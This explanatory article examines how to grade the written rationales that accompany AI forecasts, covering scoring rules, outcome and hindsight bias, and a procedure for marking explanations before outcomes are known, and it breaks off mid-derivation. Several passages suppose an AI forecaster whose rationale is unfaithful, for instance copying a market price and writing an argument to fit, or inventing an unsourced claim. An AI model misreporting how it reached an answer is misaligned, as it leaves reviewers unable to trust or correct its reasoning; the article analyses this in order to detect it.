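# Evaluating the Written Explanations That Accompany AI Forecasts

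## What is a forecast rationale, and what can it be graded on?

A forecast rationale is the written explanation that a forecaster submits with a forecast for others to read. Someone who puts a 70% probability on an election result might cite recent polls, past polling errors and a reason to expect high turnout. Human forecasters have written rationales for years on public forecasting platforms, and AI forecasters now write them too. These systems use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT) to estimate the probability of future events.

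A forecast with a rationale gives the reader a number and a written explanation. Anyone can score the number once the outcome is known. The outcome reveals much less about the quality of the explanation, because a forecast can be wrong despite a sound argument or right despite a made-up statistic.

### From question to rationale

Every forecast question needs resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what counts as a yes. "Will the economy weaken?" is too vague to score. In an early 2026 tournament for bots (automated forecasters), the forecasting platform Metaculus asked a question with a checkable answer: whether OpenAI would file the registration papers for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026.

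Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the report on that tournament, contains the full prompt behind the platform's own bots. A program searches the news, then pastes the question, background, resolution criteria, fine print, a long news summary and today's date into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The last line of the model's output is a probability.

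The text above that last line is a rationale, because others can read it. It is also part of the model's chain of thought, the text that a language model generates before its answer. A model generates text piece by piece, and the text it has already written can influence what follows, so an argument can shape the number only if the model writes it first.

A model's written rationale is often separate from the reasoning that produced its forecast. Many current models reason at length before writing the text that the user sees, and developers commonly hide that reasoning or show only a summary. This reasoning matters for accuracy. Metaculus ran eight models in a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 in the higher-reasoning version and 4.6 in the standard one, on a scale where 0 marks average accuracy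 among the competing bots. Both versions had the same prompt, including the same instructions for the rationale, so the extra accuracy presumably came from reasoning that the rationale's reader may never see.

The number can also change after the model has written its text. Metaculus' bots run the prompt five times and submit an aggregate of the five forecasts. If the runs give 55%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 90%, and the bot submits the median, the forecast is 70%, but one of the five texts explains a forecast of 90%. Builders aggregate because it tends to help. Metaculus reports that the best single bot in the spring tournament scored −4.51 against a team of human professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Some builders also adjust the result with a formula, such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to correct new probabilities. *AI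 forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that beat the human crowd only after this adjustment.

In other designs, the text has more influence on the final number. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. A bad but persuasive argument from one model could therefore sway the final model. When a program takes the median of five numbers instead, a bad argument can affect the result only through the number from its own run.

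Readers usually see none of this machinery. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for instance, presents probabilities from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of human experts, and reproduces the AI rationales as the systems supplied them, changing only the formatting. Benchmarks mostly don't evaluate the rationales. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a probability and a short rationale on 1,367 real events and logged both, but used only the probabilities in its quantitative evaluation.

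### How the number gets its score

The most common score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

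The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90% to sound more decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Understating her confidence would also worsen her expected score.

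Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. Measuring it takes many forecasts, and good calibration isn't enough by itself. In Metaculus' spring tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A bot that answered 33% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated over the season but useless, with an average Brier score of about 0.22.

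Forecasts of quantities, such as an oil price, need a different scoring method. A forecaster can state quantiles. A 90% quantile of $100 means a 90% chance that the price ends up at or below $100. Quantile loss is based on the distance between the quantile and the actual value. For a quantile at level τ, the loss is τ times the distance if the actual value lies above the quantile, and (1 − τ) times the distance if it lies below. With the 90% quantile at $100, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points if the price is $110 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 point if it is $90. Over many questions, the forecaster does best by reporting the quantiles she believes.

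### An invented forecast

The following forecast is invented, as are the country, the bank and the figures.

> **Question:** Will the Central Bank of Norland cut its policy rate by 30 June?
>
> **Forecast, made on 1 April:** 70%
>
> **Rationale:**
> 1. Norland's statistics office reported on 31 March that annual inflation had fallen to 2.3%, against the bank's target of 2%.
> 2. In 12 of the 20 earlier cases where inflation came within half a point of the target, the bank cut its rate within three months.
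> 3. When inflation falls and the policy rate stays the same, the real cost of borrowing rises, which gives the bank a reason to cut.
> 4. Most members of the bank's rate-setting committee already favour a cut.
> 5. A cut by 30 June is therefore more likely than the past record alone implies.

The five sentences of the text are, in order, a cited fact, a base rate (how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, here 12 in 20, or 60%), a causal step, an assertion with no source, and the conclusion. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 if the bank cuts and 0.49 if it does not, but the five sentences are the same in either case.

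A grader can put four separate questions to them.

| Question | What the grader needs | How the Norland forecast could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Support:** does the evidence available at the time establish the claims? | The sources, as they stood on 1 April | It fails already: the claim about the committee has no source |
| **Validity:** if the claims were all true, would they justify the conclusion? | The text and the question | The base rate counts cuts within a year, though the question allows three months |
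| **Coherence:** does the stated number fit the argument? | The text and the number | The same text accompanies a forecast of 50%, below the base rate |
| **Faithfulness:** does the text report what actually produced the number? | Evidence about the system itself | The system copied 70% from a prediction market and never mentions it |

The base rate gives 60%. The causal step adds little to that, because falling inflation also raised the real cost of borrowing in the 20 earlier cases, so the base rate already reflects it. The rise from 60% to 70% therefore rests almost entirely on the claim that a majority of the committee favours a cut, which is the one sentence without a source. The argument is still valid, since such a majority would be a good reason to go above the base rate. It is also coherent, since 70% is higher than 60%, as the conclusion requires. A grader who checked only whether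 the reasoning was valid and coherent would pass it, but one who checked each claim for evidence would find none given for the committee claim.

If the rationale left out the committee claim and used a base rate for cuts within a year, its remaining factual claims could all be true and easy to look up, so it would pass on support. But its argument would no longer work, because a bank that usually cuts within a year may well not cut within three months.

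A rationale can be well supported, valid and coherent without being faithful. Suppose the committee claim has a good source, but the system took its 70% from a market price and wrote the five sentences to fit. The argument would then have played no part in producing the forecast. Systems often have access to such prices; Yang and colleagues, for example, gave every model the latest market prices along with the news. A rationale can also be faithful but unsupported, as when a model invents the committee majority, relies on it to reach 70%, and reports exactly that. Reading a rationale more closely can't settle whether it is faithful, so researchers test faithfulness by experimenting on the system.

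A grader can answer all four questions on the day of the forecast, because none of them requires the outcome. The grader also can't infer the answers from the outcome. If the bank cuts in June, a forecaster who went from 60% to 70% because of a majority that did not exist scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 for one who left the claim out and stayed at 60%.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

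The best AI systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters on standard questions about events in the coming weeks and months. Several comparisons suggest this, but each has its own weakness, and all of them score only the numerical forecasts.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports accuracy index scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for LLMs with no special tuning. An infallible forecaster would score 100, and one who answered 50% to everything would score 50. Harford explains that someone would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that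 didn't. That corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so even the leaders are far from certainty.

The institute announced in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. P-values this high mean that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that there is none. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), had still put superforecasters modestly ahead.

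The human predictions in the comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected them from superforecasters, and they cover different questions. The institute corrects for this with a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable over time. The main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the point is correct, and the institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

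*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the roughly half of ForecastBench that draws on prediction markets, where forecasters are given the market price. Of the entries with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system that repeated the price would have outscored most of the field. This is a problem for grading rationales because a forecaster can score well on those questions without any reasoning.

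Metaculus runs a live contest between a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records and clear rationales, and the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. When a yes-or-no question resolves Yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bot probability / professional probability). If the bots gave 70% and the professionals 80%, the score is −13.4, and 0 is a tie. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer season. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Even so, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

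An AI won the Metaculus Cup, which humans and bots enter together, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that the cup covers only four months, so it does not test forecasts over years. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but the specialists he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

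### Why readers cannot simply check the reasoning against their own

Checking a rationale by thinking the question through and comparing conclusions works if the reader is the better forecaster. On the ForecastBench index, however, an ordinary person scores 62.8 and the best systems score 68.8, which correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.138 and 0.097. An ordinary reader who overrules the system whenever the two disagree ends up with her own forecasts, whose squared errors are on average about 40% larger than the system's.

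A reader's agreement is also a poor test of a rationale. She will accept one that matches what she already believed even when both are wrong, and fluent text easily wins her agreement. Harford remarks that experts and LLMs share "a talent for plausible self-justification".

She also can't easily redo the research. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

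She can still make narrower checks that take little forecasting skill. She can look for the committee's published minutes, recount the 20 earlier cases, or notice that a forecast of 50% seems inconsistent with a base rate of 60% and two reasons to go higher. Deciding whether a committee majority should add ten percentage points or twenty takes more skill, and her judgement on that is less reliable than the judgement she is trying to check.

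## Does an explanation make a forecast easier or harder to assess afterwards?

Brier scores take a long time to distinguish two forecasters of slightly different skill. Suppose the true chance of a rate cut in Norland is 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. If the bank cuts, they score 0.16 and 0.09, so the less accurate forecaster does better by 0.07 (lower scores are better). If it does not cut, they score 0.36 and 0.49, and the more accurate forecaster does better by 0.13. On average, the more accurate forecaster does better by 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01.

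Luck easily outweighs a lead that small. On any one question the lead is either +0.13 or −0.07, a gap of 0.20, so its standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically stray from their average) is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098. That is almost ten times the average lead of 0.01. The standard deviation of the average lead over n independent questions, called the standard error, is 0.098/√n. A common rule of thumb is to attribute a lead to skill once it reaches two standard errors. Setting 2 × 0.098/√n equal to 0.01 shows that this takes about 384 questions.

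With 384 questions, the better forecaster would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time, because her measured lead is about as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. She would need roughly 775 questions for an 80% chance of passing. After 20 questions, the 70% forecaster has a one-in-four chance of being ahead.

Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect. If the weaker forecaster says 80% instead of 70%, 96 questions are enough, but if he says 65%, it takes about 1,500. Metaculus' spring contest between bots and professionals had 99. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same central bank may all depend on one inflation report, in which case they provide much less information than ten unrelated questions.

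### What an explanation adds

An explanation lets a reviewer learn something from a single forecast. Suppose two forecasters each gave the Norland cut 70%, and the bank cuts on 10 July, ten days after the deadline. Both score 0.49. In their explanations, one forecaster went through the meetings before 30 June and overestimated the support for a cut, while the other argued that the bank would cut "this summer" and so had misread the resolution criteria. These errors need different remedies, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the scores alone which forecaster made which error.

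A rationale also helps a reviewer judge whether a forecast came true for the stated reasons or by luck. Suppose the bank does cut in June, but only because a large lender has collapsed, and inflation has meanwhile risen back to 4%. The 70% forecast earns a good score of 0.09, although it rested on low inflation and a committee that wanted to cut for that reason. A reviewer who has the rationale can see that the cut happened for a different reason. She should still be cautious, since the forecaster may have allowed for a banking crisis in the 70% without writing it down.

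These checks don't replace the hundreds of questions, because the forecaster chose which claims to write down, and because four claims about one bank are no more independent than four questions about it.

Explanations can also show whether several forecasts rest on the same evidence. Suppose three analysts each put a 70% probability on a terrorist leader being in a certain building. If they started from even odds and used unrelated sources, each estimate corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the three gives 343 to 27, or about 93%. If all three relied on the same informant, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. A reader who sees only the three probabilities can't tell which case applies. The sources also matter in a later review, because if the forecasts were wrong because one informant lied, they should count as a single mistake.

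The terrorist example comes from a FutureSearch employee's reply to *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, a 2024 essay by Schwarz and colleagues at the company. The essay argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, and that most of this value is wasted. FutureSearch sells a forecasting system built around such reasons and models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

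The essay divides a rationale into facts, which should come with links to primary sources; reasons, which are the prose argument; and models, which are calculations with inputs that a reader can change. Norland's base rate is a very small model. A reader who finds that the bank cut in 11 of the 20 earlier cases, not 12, can lower 60% to 55%. She has no similar way to correct a paragraph about the bank's cautious mood.

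Published forecasts often leave out all three. The essay's examples include a Good Judgment report on the origins of Covid-19, for which 50 superforecasters gave probabilities. According to Schwarz and colleagues, the report says that the forecasters used base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but doesn't specify them. If new evidence settled the question, a reader could score the forecasts but could not find out which base rate had misled the forecasters who favoured the wrong answer.

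The essay attributes this partly to the need for many questions, which also makes scoring slow. Tournaments usually need 30 or more to identify the best forecasters statistically, and few people can spend ten hours on each. In one project on the risks of AI, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or under an hour and a half per question. Documenting one answer leaves a forecaster less time to avoid blunders on the others.

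The replies beneath the essay are more sceptical. One commenter points out that rationales take a lot of work to produce and that numbers are often enough, just as people use weather forecasts without reading the meteorology because the forecasts have a good track record. People can also see from the numbers alone when opinion has shifted and where two of them disagree, so they know what to discuss. The commenter suspects that decision-makers ask for rationales partly because they distrust the numbers. If so, AI-written rationales might only change the complaint from "they're just making up numbers" to "it's all based on LLM hallucinations".

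Schwarz replies that senior people often glance at a calibration chart, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use it. That is a good argument that clients want explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations help anyone judge a forecast later. The objection about effort has weakened since 2024, at least for writing, because AI systems now produce rationales in minutes, though checking them still takes a reader's time. The objection about trust still stands. A later commenter, who works in pharmaceutical research, takes it further and wants an evaluator to assess whether the evidence established each important claim or only suggested it, and to seal that assessment before the outcome is known.

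### How the outcome changes a reader's judgement

Readers must use discretion to judge a forecaster's argument, and knowing the outcome can influence their judgment, whereas their opinion of her can't change her Brier score.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in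 both versions.

Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average. The real effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions and many said they had repeated their earlier answer. The researchers asked eight students afterwards whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

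Taking the outcome into account can be reasonable. A physician may know things about the patient that the evaluator does not, so a death is some evidence that she missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey removed that possibility in another experiment, where 40 subjects rated other people's choices between gambles on a fair roulette wheel, about which nobody could have had inside knowledge. The subjects still rated a choice 9.91 points higher after a win than after a loss, on a scale from −30 to 30.

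When a forecaster submits only "70%", readers don't know what evidence she had, so they have some reason to treat the outcome as a clue to how good it was. A full rationale shows them the evidence and removes most of that reason. But the outcome swayed the roulette subjects even though they had all the relevant facts, so it may also sway readers who have a full rationale.

A much larger replication found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 online participants the bypass case and told each of them only one outcome. Those who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision 1.78 on average, compared with 0.68 for those who read that it had failed. Most participants thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who thought it should not, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96.

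The replication used a single scenario. Every participant knew an outcome when rating the decision, so the study can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Anyone correcting old reviews of forecasts for outcome bias would need to know this. Participants in both studies also judged decisions to act, and readers may judge a written argument for a probability differently.

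Hindsight bias is a separate problem. Once people know an outcome, they overestimate how foreseeable it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments. Students read a description, in about 150 words, of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups each read that a different one of those outcomes had occurred, so three of the four groups received false information.

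Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and groups. In every one, participants who read an outcome rated it more likely than those who did not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This happened whether or not the report was true.

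The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered, and this finding bears most directly on written explanations. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who knew no outcome rated this fact 4.28, those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. A reader of the Norland rationale could easily be influenced in the same way. If the bank cuts, the fall in inflation looks decisive, and if it doesn't, the missing source for the committee claim looks like an obvious flaw, even though the source is missing in both cases.

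Telling people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce the effect. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and the average effect fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2. In a further group, who guessed what uninformed students had answered, the effect was 8.7 points. Explicit warnings may not be enough either. *I knew it all along*, a later account of this research, describes a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted after he told participants about it and instructed them to avoid it.

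Replications of these experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the version that told people to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found the bias again. The gap between the groups was 0.60 standard deviations, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. The same entry lists two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, that failed to find the bias. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 participants and found a smaller effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The bias probably exists, but the failed attempts are a reason not to treat 10 points as a standard correction.

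In one respect, hindsight bias is a reason to write more down. In early 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to forecast what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they asked the same people to recall their forecasts. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. With a dated record of both the probability and the reasons for it, nobody has to rely on memory for either.

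### Added detail and wording that fits either outcome

An explanation can mislead before anyone knows the outcome, and the effect may carry over into later reviews. For example, added detail can make a story more convincing but less probable. A cut in Norland after a rise in unemployment can't be more likely than a cut for any reason, because a cut for any reason includes that case. Yet the more detailed story may seem more likely because it supplies a cause.

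*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together, even though requiring an extra event cannot make an outcome more likely.

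Explaining an outcome can also affect the person who writes the explanation. Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, covers experiments in which people explained or imagined a possible event and then thought it more likely. He suggests that people have to treat the event as true temporarily to explain it, and that they then interpret the other evidence in that light. A forecaster who writes three paragraphs on why the bank will cut could therefore come to think a cut is more likely.

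Some details in a rationale add events that all have to happen, which lowers the probability of the whole story. If a story needs five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 33%. Other details add evidence, such as the date of the inflation report and a link to it in the Norland rationale. These make the rationale easier to check without adding anything else that has to happen. Reviewers who simply reward detail will confuse the two kinds, and raters' preference for longer text could make the problem worse.

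Some rationales have the opposite fault and fit every outcome. For example, "Falling inflation gives the bank room to act, although the committee may prefer to wait for more data" is true whether or not the bank cuts rates, so a reviewer would find nothing in it to mark wrong. Its author can quote the first half if the bank cuts and the second half if it doesn't.

Metaculus' prompt for its own bots asks for a Yes scenario and a No scenario, so every rationale contains a story that fits whichever outcome occurs. Considering both sides may well improve the forecast. But a reviewer who reads only the scenario that came true will think the model predicted it, even if the model gave that scenario a 10% probability. The rationale is much easier to assess if it also includes how much weight the model gave each scenario and why.

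A simple way to detect wording of this kind is to hide the forecast probability and ask several readers to guess it from the text. If their guesses range from 30% to 80%, the text is too vague for the outcome to count against it. Economists have used a more formal version of this idea to decide when a failed forecast discredits its explanation.

### When a failed forecast also discredits its explanation

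Central banks publish forecasts together with a narrative, which they often use to justify a policy. A bank might forecast inflation of 6.25% this year and 5.25% next year, explain that high energy prices are keeping inflation up but should ease, and raise its interest rate by one percentage point. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2017), in *Evaluating Forecasts, Narratives and Policy Using a Test of Invariance*, ask when systematic failure of the numerical forecasts means that the narrative was wrong too. They define systematic failure as large, persistent gaps between the forecasts and what happened, so a single miss does not count.

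The 2016 working paper *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* sets out four steps for evaluating a forecast's narrative. First, an evaluator turns the narrative back into a number, called the derived forecast, and compares it with the published one. If the two closely match, the narrative describes the forecast. Second, the evaluator checks whether the published forecasts failed systematically and whether the derived forecasts failed with them. If both did, the narrative fails too, and the third step is to treat any policy based on it as no longer justified. The last step is to find out whether the policy change caused the forecasts to fail.

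Turning text into numbers can work well. Castle and colleagues describe research on the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, in which Stekler and Symington scored how optimistic or pessimistic the text was on the scale of economic growth rates. Ericsson then calibrated these scores against past growth, and the calibrated scores closely matched the Fed staff's growth forecasts for 2006 to 2010. The Fed keeps those forecasts confidential for five years.

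A forecast's text and numbers don't always match well. In *Inefficient Forecast Narratives* (2026), Foltas used BERT, an older kind of language model, to classify 19,300 paragraphs from German business-cycle reports. Using only the text, the model did modestly but clearly better than chance at predicting whether the reports' consumption forecasts would turn out too high or too low. The human forecasters had apparently written down relevant information that they did not fully use in their numbers. In such a case, the text gives a later reviewer additional information, but a wrong number is weaker evidence that the text was wrong.

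A forecast can fail without discrediting the theory behind it. Castle and colleagues give the example of Apollo 13, whose oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon in 1970. NASA's forecast of when the crew would reach the moon was badly wrong, and so was its account of what the mission would achieve. Newton's laws and NASA's methods of calculation were fine, and NASA used both to bring the crew home. The paper works through the possible causes of repeated misses in a similar way. Its main cases, for a narrative that closely matches the forecasts, are these:

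| Why the forecasts kept missing | The forecasting model | The narrative and the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data on the current state of the economy | Survives | Fail |
| The model assumed the wrong long-run average | Fails | Fail |
| The economy's average shifted and the model did not adapt | Fails | Fail |
| Random shocks | Survives | Fail, but such shocks rarely cause repeated misses |

The narrative fails in every row because it contained the same prediction as the numerical forecast. The model can still be sound because it describes what follows from given data. An AI rationale can likewise be wrong about the data but right about what follows from them. If the Norland statistics office later corrects its inflation figure from 2.3% to 3.8%, the rationale's account of the economy was wrong, but its reasoning from inflation to rate cuts may still be sound.

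The fourth step needs a test of invariance, meaning that a relationship stays the same when policy changes. Suppose that in a bank's model, a one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by half a point. That estimate is useful only if it remains true after the bank changes its rates. To find the dates when the average interest rate jumped, a program creates a variable for every date in the rate's history, equal to 1 up to that date and 0 afterwards, and keeps the ones that help to explain the interest rate. It then adds those variables to the model of inflation. If the model is right about the effect of interest rates, the added variables should not improve it, because the interest rate already accounts for the jumps. If they do improve it, past policy changes altered the relationship, and the next change probably will too.

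A bank can run this test before it acts, without waiting for its forecasts to fail. Castle and colleagues tried it on simulated economies. In one simulation, nothing unexpected happened to the economy's average, but the bank's model was wrong about how policy worked. Raising the interest rate in response to the inflation forecasts was enough to make those forecasts miss.

This is hard to apply to AI forecasts because a single result can't show a systematic failure. Even well-calibrated 70% forecasts should resolve No 30% of the time. Repeated forecasts can provide the evidence. Suppose a bot gives a 70% chance of a rate cut every quarter, each time explaining that inflation near the target makes a cut likely, and only two cuts occur in 12 quarters. If 70% were right and the quarters were independent, two or fewer cuts would occur about once in 5,000 such runs. The result is therefore evidence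 against the explanation as well as the probability. If the bot wrote a new explanation every quarter, its errors would be harder to detect, because no explanation would be used often enough to fail repeatedly.

Human forecasters do repeat their mistakes. An Economics Observatory article on forecast failure describes "hedgehog graphs", in which successive forecasts stick out from the line of actual results like spines. It uses official forecasts of British productivity as an example and suggests that forecasters often keep using models past their "use-by date". A series of rationales could show whether they also kept the same reasons.

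### What makes an explanation useful later

An explanation helps a later reviewer most when it states things that could turn out wrong. A better version of the Norland rationale might read:

> The committee meets on 12 May and 16 June, so it has two chances to cut before the deadline. The bank cut within three months in 12 of 20 similar cases, which gives 60%. I add ten points because the March minutes show five of seven members in favour. If inflation is above 3% in April, I would lower my forecast to 40%.

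A reviewer can see that the author understood the deadline, look up the minutes, and question the ten points separately from the base rate. If inflation rises above 3%, she can check whether the author lowered the forecast to 40%. She can do all of this without deciding whether the argument was "good" in general, a judgement that outcomes easily distort.

The same explanation could still do harm if the reviewer first reads it after the bank's decision and gives it a single overall mark. She would be in much the same position as the people who rated the bypass operation. The explanation could also lead a developer to fix the wrong fault. If the system actually copied its 70% from a prediction market, correcting its base rate would not improve its next forecast.

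The experiments on outcome bias, hindsight bias and added detail used short passages prepared by researchers, and the studies of economic narratives used reports and minutes written by people. The biases belong to the reader, so they probably also affect people reading AI rationales, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from these studies. The closest thing to evidence about AI text here comes from Schwarz and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models struggled to produce really good reasons but were useful for building simple models. That was a developer's impression of much older systems, and the essay reports no test of whether readers were any better at judging the forecasts afterwards.

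## How should the number and the explanation be scored separately?

A reviewer can grade the explanation while the question is still open, so that the outcome doesn't distort her view of the argument. She can then score the number for accuracy when the question resolves, and keep that score separate from her grade for the explanation.

### A procedure in five steps

For the Norland forecast, which gave a 70% chance of a rate cut by 30 June, the procedure would look like this:

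1. On 1 April, the forecaster submits the probability and the rationale together. The platform stores both with a timestamp, along with copies of the cited sources.
2. In April, graders read the rationale without the probability. They mark its support and validity and write down the probability that the text seems to imply. The platform then locks their marks.
3. The graders see the 70% and mark coherence.
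4. When the question resolves, a program calculates the Brier score. Nobody changes the earlier marks.
5. The platform publishes the marks and the Brier score next to each other, without a total.

The timestamp stops anyone from improving the argument later, and the saved sources show a grader the evidence as it stood on 1 April, even if a web page has changed since. The text and the number should also come from the same run of the model. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), a model gave consistently higher probabilities when its prompt asked for a rationale. A developer who takes the number from one run and the text from another may therefore publish an explanation of a forecast the model did not make. If a bot submits the median of five runs, the platform should keep all five texts, each with its own number.

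Grading the explanation before the outcome is known, with the probability hidden, keeps both from influencing the marks. A grader who expects a cut and can see the probability might be kinder to a 70% forecast than to a 40% one. Hiding the probability means deleting sentences that restate it, such as "I therefore settle on 70%", but the base rate of 60% can stay because it is part of the argument. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, used a similar method in a tournament for human forecasters. They removed the probability and the author's identity from each rationale, and an average of 10.8 trained raters then marked it from one to five.

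Coherence needs its own pass because graders must see the number to judge whether it fits the argument. A reviewer learns little from a yes-or-no mark, since nearly all the human rationales studied in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski et al., 2026) showed the pattern "Forecast and Rationale Align". It is more informative to compare the stated forecast with the probability that graders think the text implies. If the graders think the Norland text implies 55% on average, the stated 70% is 15 points too high for the argument as they read it.

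Graders should not change their marks after 30 June, even if the outcome exposes a mistake they missed. They can record the mistake in a separate, dated note. The procedure doesn't cover faithfulness, because testing it requires experiments on the system.

With separate results, a reviewer can distinguish four situations:

| | Good Brier score | Bad Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound text** | Nothing obvious to fix | Could easily be bad luck on one question; over hundreds, the graders are probably missing a fault |
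| **Unsound text** | Good luck, or a good source that the text never mentions, such as a market price | There is a fault to fix, though it may not have caused the miss |

A false claim can improve a forecaster's score, as the invented committee majority did, so a single score is very weak evidence of whether the explanation was sound.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI agents' research sessions with errors ended in the correct prediction about as often as sessions without them. The researchers examined 150 sessions by advanced agents on 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The errors they verified by hand included overstated evidence and changes in probability without sufficient support. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal such errors, but 30 questions are too few to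 rule out a moderate difference in accuracy. The result could also mean that many of the errors were harmless.

### Why a combined score is risky

A platform that wants a single ranking might add the text grade to the accuracy score. This can give forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a cut has probability q, but reports p. Her Brier loss is (1 − p)² if the bank cuts and p² if it doesn't, so her expected loss is:

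q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

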